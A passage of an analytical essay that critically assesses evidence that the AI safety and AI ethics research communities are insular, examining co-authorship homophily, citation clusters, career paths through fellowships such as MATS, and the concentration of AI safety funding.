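They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because homophily among such authors would be 100% by definition. If a safety author and an ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both their scores, and whatever it was about, at least one of them would no longer be focused exclusively on one field.

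The 17% of ties that cross between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one group or the other. The paper doesn't give the rule, but they presumably chose the group whose terms each author used more. If so, a researcher with 55% safety vocabulary counts as a safety researcher. Her work with a colleague at 45% then counts as a tie between the groups, and her work with a colleague at 60% counts as evidence of a silo, though all three may work on much the same problems. The published version links to the code and data, so another team could recalculate the figures with mixed authors as a separate group.

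### Co-authors share labels by construction

The labels cause a second problem. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors based on their papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label even if they have no preference for working with people in their own group.

Suppose two researchers write one paper together and each write two more with other people, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each researcher is labelled by the topic of most of their three papers. If the joint paper is about safety, each researcher gets the safety label if at least one of their other two papers is also about safety, which has a probability of 3/4. The chance that both get the same label is therefore (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, rather than the 50% expected if their labels were independent. Two researchers who write all their papers together always get the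 same label.

Neither null model corrects for this. Shuffling the authors' labels and randomising their co-authors both break the connection between a person's label and the papers that produced it. A better test, which Roytburg and Miller did not run, would keep every author list intact, shuffle the subjects among the papers, and then recalculate the authors' labels. The shuffled data would still include the homophily that comes from sharing papers, so only homophily above that level would show that researchers sort themselves by field.

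In their second network, each point is a paper, and a tie joins two papers that share an author. This avoids the problem because a paper's label comes only from its own vocabulary, so a shared author doesn't force two papers to match. Homophily in this network was 71.2%. By the same calculation as before, chance would give about 52%, so the excess is about 0.40 of the possible maximum, well below the 0.66 for authors. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few "bridge" authors who connect the two literatures. The shared labels could also explain some of the difference by inflating the figure for authors.

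The 0.40 figure is the better estimate of the separation, but it mostly measures how far people stick to one subject, as specialists in every field do. Showing that safety and ethics are unusually far apart would require calculating the same figure for two specialisms whose researchers are not in dispute with each other, such as machine translation and speech recognition.

### Who counts as safety

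The word lists don't match the communities very well either. The safety list includes "interpretability", "explainability", "testing" and "validation", while the ethics list includes "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "transparency". A method for telling applicants why a bank's software refused them a loan could count as safety, and a proposal to regulate superintelligence could count as ethics.

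*Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts 69,290 conference papers, defines safety more narrowly. Its safety class covers frontier systems and misalignment, while truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI have a separate class, on the grounds that researchers in both fields claim that work. Moving papers on these topics out of Roytburg and Miller's safety group would change many authors' labels and could raise or lower the homophily.

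The choice of conferences matters even more for the charge of insularity. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they lack peer review and partly to avoid counting papers twice, and they acknowledge that they also missed workshops, journals and company reports. Much of the AI safety community publishes in those places or on LessWrong. "Safety" in this data therefore includes a lot of mainstream machine-learning research on robustness and on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its rules. The researchers who did this work may never have thought of themselves as part of the community that Karnofsky and Transformer criticised.

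### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0%. They concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a few people who link them and would be fragile without those people.

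The null models don't support much of this. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains and the top 1% carry 52.9%. The differences from the results with the real labels are statistically significant but small. The chains run through a few prolific people however the network is divided, as one would expect in a field where a few senior researchers put their names on dozens of papers.

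The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both null models. After 200 removals, the top 5% carried 50.8% of chains in the real network, 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with randomised co-authors, so the real network held up slightly better than the first null model and far better than the second.

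The last measure was reachability, the share of pairs that a chain of a given length can connect. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller took the shortfall as evidence that something impedes collaboration between the fields. Their figures for pairs within each field complicate that reading:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
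|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, because the ethics network is sparser, which lowers every figure that involves it. Cross-group pairs are the least connected only at three steps, and by seven steps the gap between them and the average within-group pair is no longer statistically significant.

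The 21.5% also looks too high. Shuffling two labels over a fixed network should give, on average, the figure for all pairs combined. If the group sizes are those of the pure safety and pure ethics authors in the data, the three figures for five steps average 18.6%. Even if every mixed author counted as safety, the average would be only 20.9%. This may be because the shuffle assigned labels to mixed authors, while the real figure excluded them. Mixed authors probably have more papers and co-authors than other authors, so including them would raise the chance figure. If 18.6% is the right comparison, the shortfall is under two percentage points instead of nearly five.

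The evidence that holds up shows that researchers at these conferences tend to work on either safety or ethics and to write with others in the same field. But safety and ethics researchers are almost as well connected to each other in the network as ethics researchers are among themselves.

### The safety community's own map

A smaller co-authorship map represents the AI safety community more closely. Social-science PhD students used reading lists and followed prominent researchers to pick 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners treat as the canon. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network.

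People who had changed or combined affiliations connected much of the network, making up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest chains between others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below the elite universities in centrality, because their staff wrote more with one another. Overall, institutions collaborated with other types of institution almost as often as chance would predict. The assortativity coefficient was 0.087, measured on the same scale as the 0.66 above.

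Those figures suggest that the safety community isn't isolated from universities, at least on its best-known papers. But the choice of papers may partly explain that result. Critics of the map pointed out that it omitted many papers from fellowship programmes, which pair newcomers with mentors from elsewhere, and that including them would at least double its size. Universities could also appear more prominent than they are, because fellows often list the university where they are studying. And a map of only safety papers can't show whether their authors also write with people outside the field.

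### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by where they came from rather than by keyword labels. Their ethics collection has all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT between 2018 and July 2025. Their safety collection has 1,780 papers from an earlier set of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. It includes preprints and represents the safety community better than the conference data does, but it leaves out forum posts.

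One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three detailed risk categories, from a list of 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. In ethics, these included the management of workers by algorithm, data collection without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. In safety, they included self-improving systems, collusion between AI agents, and models whose stated reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. The methods differed too. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, but safety researchers hardly ever do. Ethics researchers had not taken up the safety practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

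Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then recategorized the papers using the combined list, so an ethics paper could fall into a safety category and vice versa. They identified seven areas of overlap, including explanations of model behavior, unreliable benchmarks, failures when data change, and malicious use. The two fields often study the same subject for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold somebody accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. A lack of contact between the fields may be harmless where their subjects differ, but a safety researcher who studies misleading benchmarks without reading the ethics literature on them is probably missing something.

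Abstracts in the two fields have also grown more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the lists were in each year. The increase in similarity came mainly from safety papers moving towards the average ethics paper. They warn that although the fields may be converging, AI writing tools may instead be making all scientific prose sound the same. Both fields have also been studying chatbots since chatbots became popular, which could make their abstracts more similar even if the two groups don't read each other's work.

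To see whether they do engage with each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined four modes of engagement:

- *radical confrontation*, an attempt to discredit the other field
- *disengagement*, in which a paper doesn't engage with the substance of the other field's work
- *compartmentalised coexistence*, in which each field pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only in words
- *critical bridging*, which maps the disagreements and looks for problems to work on together

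They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score the full text of each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it brought the two together. Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% were disengaged. The rest were classed as compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers), bridging (59) or confrontational (32).

The 95.4% is hard to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but using a model to classify papers can't separate refusal from a difference in topic. Someone proposing a faster way to audit hiring software has no particular reason to discuss the loss of control over AI. As with homophily, the figure needs a comparison, such as the share of papers in one branch of medicine that engage with the aims of another. The count of confrontational papers is easier to interpret. They make up less than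 1% of the total, which suggests that any hostility between the fields is mostly expressed outside their research papers.

### What citations add

Citations are better evidence than co-authorship of whether a group hears outside views. Co-authors have to know each other and often share an employer, but a researcher may closely read and cite people on the other side without ever writing with them. Citations also show who cites whom, so they would reveal an imbalance if ethics researchers often cited safety papers but safety researchers never cited ethics papers, which a co-authorship network would not show.

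Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations partly because citations have a direction, which makes it harder to measure how separate two groups are. They also regard citations as a noisy sign of influence, since people cite papers they have barely read and papers they think are wrong. They accept that their results show social and institutional separation but don't rule out an exchange of ideas.

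The closest thing to a citation study of AI safety comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its Map of Science clusters papers by which ones cite which, without regard to vocabulary. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used keywords to find potentially relevant clusters, then read samples of the papers and kept the clusters in which at least 40% were about safety. Of the eight clusters they kept, which contained 15,197 papers, three were about robustness, two about interpretability and three about teaching machines what people want. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign.

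Much of the work on teaching machines what people want belonged with robotics, and Toner and Acharya thought its authors mostly had motives other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Technical safety research was therefore not a single group of people who cited only one another.

A ninth cluster looked more like the community that critics have in mind. It had 1,268 papers on AI risk, superintelligence and the future of AI, about 41% of them relevant to safety. Its most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Only *Concrete Problems* is a technical paper, and the others are books by well-known futurists or philosophers. The arguments for taking AI catastrophe seriously were therefore in a separate cluster from most of the technical research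 that might prevent one.

Every specialism has its own cluster, so having one isn't in itself a sign of insularity. The AI risk cluster was also of fairly ordinary size. Toner and Acharya counted nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, with over 1.9 million papers between them, or roughly 950 each. CSET built these clusters before August 2021, so the data predate ChatGPT and most of the field's growth.

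A later CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), also covered ethics topics. It found 18 citation clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used a word associated with trustworthy AI, such as "fairness", "safety" or "privacy". One was about algorithmic fairness and another about gender bias in language software. Six were about attacks on AI systems, and others covered explanations and privacy. Work on fairness and work on adversarial attacks thus fell into separate clusters, as the co-authorship data would suggest.

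The clusters did cite one another. Toney and Probasco linked two clusters whenever there were more than four citations between them in a year, and they found enough links to call the clusters strongly connected. But five citations a year is a low threshold for clusters that can contain thousands of papers. The ten papers that the 18 clusters cited most all came from three clusters, on explanations, adversarial attacks and training models on data that stay on users' devices, and none came from the fairness cluster. This may only reflect the clusters' sizes, since larger clusters supply more citations.

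Their results also show that a list of safety terms is a poor guide to who belongs to the AI safety community. Papers that used the word "safety" turned up in 9,120 clusters, compared with 958 for "fairness". In earlier work they had found AI papers that used "safety" for such things as checking whether cyclists wore helmets. Unlike "fairness", which names a research topic, "safety" is a word that engineers in many fields use.

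On the ethics side, *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) studies citations directly. It starts from 207 papers at the conference, adds every paper in two large databases that cites them or that they cite, and uses the links to identify groups of related work. It maps the work around one ethics conference and has no matching set of safety papers, so it can't show how much the two fields cite each other.

Some of the distance between the AI ethics and AI safety communities may predate both. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) tracked citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. Social scientists have not cited AI research in proportion to its growth, and they especially neglect papers from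 specialist conferences and industry. The ethics community grew partly out of the social study of technology and the safety community works largely on technical problems, so the two would probably cite each other little even if they had never quarrelled.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies compares how often safety and ethics researchers cite each other with what would be expected by chance. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) makes this kind of comparison between countries. It compares both collaborations and citations with randomised versions of the data, and finds that the United States and China have long been diverging on both measures.

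Someone could do the same with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's two collections. The randomised version would need to keep each paper's subject, year and number of references, because otherwise the comparison would only show that the fields study different things. Papers on shared subjects, such as benchmarks or explanations, would be the most informative. If safety papers on benchmarks cited ethics papers on benchmarks much less than they cited equally relevant work from elsewhere, that would be evidence of an epistemic bubble, as it would be if ethics papers neglected safety papers in the same way.

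Accelerationists publish too few research papers for any of these methods to work, so there are no comparable figures for them. The nearest equivalents of citations in their posts and podcasts are reposts, links and guest invitations. Counting these could show whether accelerationists hear from their critics, but the counts would not be comparable with the figures for the other two communities, because sharing a post takes far less effort than writing a paper and people often share posts to mock them.

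## Careers and hiring

A labour market is closed when people enter it through a few routes and then move mostly among the same employers. Medicine is closed in this sense, since nearly all doctors come through medical school and move from one hospital to another, and few people consider that a fault. But a closed market creates two problems in a field that can't check its main predictions. Colleagues who trained in the same places are more likely to make the same errors, and people who depend on a handful of employers for their next job have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

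### Counting job moves

The basic tool is a transition table, with a row for each type of employer that people leave and a column for each type they join. The numbers in this example are invented. "Elsewhere" covers everything outside the other four groups, including study, and the table omits moves that both begin and end there.

| Left | Joined safety groups | Joined ethics groups | Joined AI companies | Joined government | Went elsewhere | Total |
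|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | 60 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| Ethics groups | 2 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 60 |
| AI companies | 18 | 4 | 70 | 4 | 44 | 140 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 16 | 20 | 52 | 12 | – | 100 |

Of the 100 people who left a safety group, 60 joined another one. As with co-authorship, the share means little without a baseline. The first four rows contain 340 moves, 84 of which ended at a safety group. If all 340 people had swapped destinations at random, about 25% of those leaving safety groups would have joined another, so the actual share is 2.4 times the chance level. Only 50% of those leaving ethics groups joined another, but there are fewer ethics jobs, so chance would give only 12%. The actual share is more than four times that.

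The columns show who gets in. Safety groups made 100 hires, of whom 60 came from other safety groups and only 16 from elsewhere.

The share of people who stay in safety depends heavily on whether safety teams inside AI companies are classified as safety groups. If all 24 people who moved from safety groups to AI companies joined safety teams there, counting those teams as safety groups would raise the share from 60% to 84%.

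The table doesn't show how many routes into the field there are. One way to measure that is to square each route's share of entrants, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. If half of the entrants came through one programme, 30% through another and 20% through a third, the result is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. Entry is then as concentrated as it would be with 2.6 equally popular routes.

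### The doors into AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, examines how the AI safety community recruits and sustains itself. It is a qualitative analysis of the community's web forums, career advice and other activities. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began identifying who does AI safety work by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

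They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrate the usual path with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Ahmed told Overthink that most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they had read the same few books.

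The study supports the claim that the community has a recognisable entry route, but it doesn't show that the route is unusually narrow. Ahmed and her co-authors deliberately described one community and left parallel ones aside, and many academic fields also have student societies and a standard reading list. They also started from an effective altruist fund, which made them likely to find people with ties to effective altruism. Some of those people were not committed to the movement. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had treated the fund's money as just another grant, and that people wearing effective altruist merchandise told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

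A funder that wants more people to enter the field has reported much the same routes into it. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked, without prompts, to list the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The funder chose whom to ask, and it probably knew more people who had come through its own programmes than people who hadn't. Respondents could name several influences, so these percentages can't be used in the formula for counting routes.

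Fellowships come later on the path and admit far fewer people. The largest is MATS, a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London that pairs new researchers with established ones. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers, or roughly 5%. Its first cohort had no open applications. Ryan Kidd, a member of that cohort and now MATS's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the participants were nominees from an introductory course on AI safety. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that employers' "hyper-selective hiring" was keeping promising candidates out of the field.

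### Where the fellows go

*Where do AI safety fellows go* has the broadest data on what fellows do next, drawn from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1% did another afterwards. The author inferred that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual stream of fellows. But someone who has never held a fellowship may still have come through a university group or an online course, so the 12.4% figure doesn't show that fellows are new to the community. It is also probably too low, because people are less likely to list less prestigious fellowships.

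A fifth of the people who did ERA, a fellowship on AI risk, went on to another fellowship. The author thought this was inefficient, while a commenter compared it to a student doing several internships before graduating.

About 80% of the profiled alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The author calls this figure preliminary, having produced it quickly with AI tools and judged case by case which jobs counted. The profiles cover an estimated third to half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship. At worst, if the profiles cover a third of alumni and none of the others work in safety, the true share would be 27%.

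MATS also reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security. This is weak corroboration because a third of the 647 profiles belong to MATS fellows. "Working on" safety can also include internships and independent research. In an earlier MATS survey, which fewer than half of the alumni of its first four programmes answered, 49% of the 72 respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was working on making AI more capable.

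The shortage of jobs is clearer among fellows who stayed on for an extension after the main programme. MATS found that within five months 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. The percentages fit a group of only about 18 people. Alumni as a whole were doing better by late 2025, when more than 200 worked for employers on a MATS list that began with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

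These figures suggest that most fellows who can be traced stay in the field. They don't show that the job market is closed, because people apply to such programmes to change careers, and most newly qualified nurses are probably still nursing a few years later too. The figures are also snapshots, whereas a transition table requires a record of each person's employers in order, including those of people who entered the field without a fellowship.

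### Individual careers

The evidence on moves between the leading companies is thinner and anecdotal. Jan Leike ran OpenAI's superalignment team and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to The Cognitive Revolution. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a former director of Harvard's student AI safety group who worked with the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then joined OpenAI. Both people stayed within a small set of employers, as expected in a closed market, but two careers can't show how common such moves are.

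The cases on the ethics side are just as scattered. Gebru worked at Google until it forced her out, while Ahmed has held posts at Princeton, the Citizen Lab, the AI Now Institute and the University of California, Los Angeles. Émile P. Torres made one of the two rarest moves in the invented table, from safety to ethics. Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement Torres now criticises, doing much of that work on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics and social justice. Researchers could start a proper count with FAccT and AIES authors, whose papers list their employers, and follow them from year to year.

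The best-known accelerationist to enter government is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House AI czar. A table of careers should also include moves within industry, such as Verdon's from Google X to his own start-up. Anyone counting such moves would first have to decide who is an accelerationist, with no fellowship or conference list to work from. It might be easier to list the officials who work on AI policy and record where each came from. That would also count people who entered government from the safety and ethics communities.

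### Selection or persuasion

If nearly everyone in a closed labour market thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, employers may have hired for skill, and the most skilled people may happen to hold that belief. Employers may instead have hired people for the belief itself, or recruits may have adopted it after joining. Only the second explanation fits the charge of selection for agreement, but all three would produce the same lopsided survey of staff.

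The MATS selection process can favour applicants who were already worried about AI, even though its scoring formula doesn't include opinions about AI risk. According to an analysis of the process, half of an applicant's score for the empirical track in summer 2026 came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. Applicants also had to describe their motivation at an earlier stage. The formula multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on everything would therefore score 80 in total with directly relevant experience, but 64 with distant experience. Relevant experience is a reasonable thing for a research programme to want, but it is more common among people who were worried about AI early enough to have sought it out.

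Some employers ask for commitment more openly. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers at more than ten organisations struggled to find people who can lead work independently and "care deeply about AI risk". Few people care deeply about a danger they consider negligible, so this requirement probably screens for beliefs as well as values. Personal recommendations may do the same. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that getting ahead is very hard without references from people trusted in the field, though he added that this is true of every competitive job market.

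People also seem to change after they join. One fellow told MATS that the most valuable part of the programme was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". The fellow's example was learning how transformers, the standard design for language models, work, which is less like indoctrination than the quote sounds out of context. Another said that being in the community made them more likely to aim big life decisions towards AI safety.

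*The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes career stories both of people who were convinced of AI risk before they entered the field and of people who were persuaded at its events. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and went on to study machine learning to prepare for safety work. He later paused his PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. Aric, a community organiser, went to a workshop on AI risk in 2022 and came out persuaded that AI safety was a big deal. The grantmaker collected these stories from people whose work she admired, so anyone who attended the same workshop and left unconvinced would be missing.

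Telling the explanations apart requires a record of people's views before and after they enter. Here is an example with invented numbers, using the average probability that each group gives to an AI catastrophe this century:

| Group | At application | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled researchers who never applied | 5% | – |
| Rejected applicants | 15% | 18% |
| Accepted applicants | 16% | 25% |

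The researchers who never applied don't share the belief, as they would if skill explained it. Most of the initial gap comes from who chose to apply, and the programme's selection among applicants added only about one percentage point. Belief then rose by nine points among accepted applicants. It also rose by three points among rejected applicants, perhaps because of the year's news, so the six-point difference may be an effect of joining.

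Accepted and rejected applicants differ in other ways, such as ability and contacts, so a fairer comparison would use people close to the cut-off. MATS is well placed to do this because its mentors rank their applicants. Those at the top get offers and those below go on a waiting list, so the last person to get an offer should resemble the first person who missed out. MATS already collects applications and surveys its alumni, so it would mainly need to ask both groups the same forecasting questions at the start and again a year later.

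Recruits who change their minds could still be responding to good arguments. If they gave a higher estimate of AI risk only when colleagues could see it, conformity would be the more likely explanation. The follow-up would also have to include people who quit. If sceptics leave and believers stay, the average estimate among the remaining staff rises even though nobody has changed their mind, and a LinkedIn search for AI safety fellowships is most likely to miss the sceptics.

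## Where the money comes from

A funder can narrow the range of views in a community without asking anyone to change their mind. It may fund only people who already agree with it, so sceptics find other work. Applicants may guess its views and shape their proposals to fit. An organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder may hesitate to criticise that funder or the ideas behind its giving.

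A funder that backs work it finds sound can look from outside like one that rewards agreement. A medical charity that pays for vaccine trials and turns down homeopaths will also end up with grantees who agree with it. The two kinds of funder differ in how they treat a good study with an unwelcome result. One that cared about soundness would renew the grant of a researcher who showed by careful methods that its main worry was misplaced. Funders seldom face that test in public, so most of the available evidence is about how many other funders a researcher could turn to after losing one.

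### The concentration index

The usual measure of opportunity is the concentration index, the sum of the funders' squared shares. With shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the index is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44

As with routes into the field, dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index, here about 2.3. A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. Because the shares are squared, the index depends mostly on the large funders, and leaving out a few small ones makes little difference.

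### AI safety philanthropy

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders, including Manifund itself, gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Astralis pools money from donors in several countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was set up to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

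| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis | not given | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 5.7% | 138 | 7.5% |
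| Concentration index | 0.54 | | 0.33 | |
| Equivalent equal funders | 1.8 | | 3.0 | |

Coefficient accounts for nearly all of the 2025 index, since its squared share is 0.722², or 0.52. Manifund's figure for Coefficient adds up the public grants of two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that figure lowers the index to 0.50, the same as if there were two equal funders. SFF's total is also slightly too high for this purpose, because about 14% of its 2025 money went to causes other than AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

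The fall in 2026 is less certain. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and cyber threats, but it had not published a list by 1 November. Without the foundation, the 2026 index would be 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 funders. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient's growth is better documented. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

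Counting organisations also understates how much of the money comes from one donor. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme. Coefficient staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected about $1 billion of Coefficient's 2026 AI grants to come from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Treating all of this as one donor's money raises the index to 0.35.

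Coefficient Giving has been trying to depend less on the couple. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million from other donors that year across all causes, more than double the previous year's amount. It changed its name from Open Philanthropy partly to signal that it now works with many donors.

### Separate funders with shared judges

Three equal funders provide three independent opinions only if they make their decisions separately. Many of the people who choose grantees in AI safety advise more than one fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz among the evaluators of that year's applications. Both are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, as is Yudkowsky. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also sits on the advisory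 board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI.

Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, three equal funders whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation. But the LessWrong version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had "been in the space for a long time", and that AI's public prominence had brought in few newly converted donors. Most of the people funding research on AI catastrophe were therefore worried about it before most of that research existed.

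Funders also overlap within individual budgets. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also helped fund the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI is therefore more independent than an organisation with one funder, but less independent than it would be if its five supporters had separate sources of money.

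### How a dominant funder could narrow belief

Coefficient openly selects by subject. Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new safety organisations, automatically rejects submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The rule restricts the subject of the work but not its conclusions, so a sceptic could in principle apply to test whether a feared catastrophe is possible.

SFF's published priorities come closer to conclusions. Manifund reports that Tallinn's include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. Someone who thinks off-switches would be useless could reasonably expect a worse reception than someone who wants to build one. However, SFF gives a large say to outside evaluators, whose recommendations can change its plans. In 2026 it expected to spend $2–4 million on its "Freedom Track", but the evaluators recommended $31 million. The organisation that runs the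 process also has power over the result, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had not taken forward some applications evaluators wanted to fund.

Applicants to Coefficient Giving can easily learn its view on how soon AI will transform the world, one of the field's most disputed questions. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in September 2026 that people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct". An applicant who expects slow progress might leave that out of a proposal. Coefficient's partial answer is that only one of its AI teams plans specifically for short timelines, while the others hedge across several possibilities. It also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

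Dependence on Coefficient is probably growing along with its grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. An organisation that triples in size on one funder's money can't easily replace that funder. Epoch's dependence matters more than most because people on all sides use its data.

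Funders can also withdraw support over what people say in public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth over statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid him a smaller grant. SFF cited a conflict of values rather than a finding about AI, but other grantees may have become more careful about what they post. Cremer's report that people kept quiet for fear of losing funding is evidence of the same worry, though it relies on private conversations and predates most of the current funding.

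### Government and company money for safety

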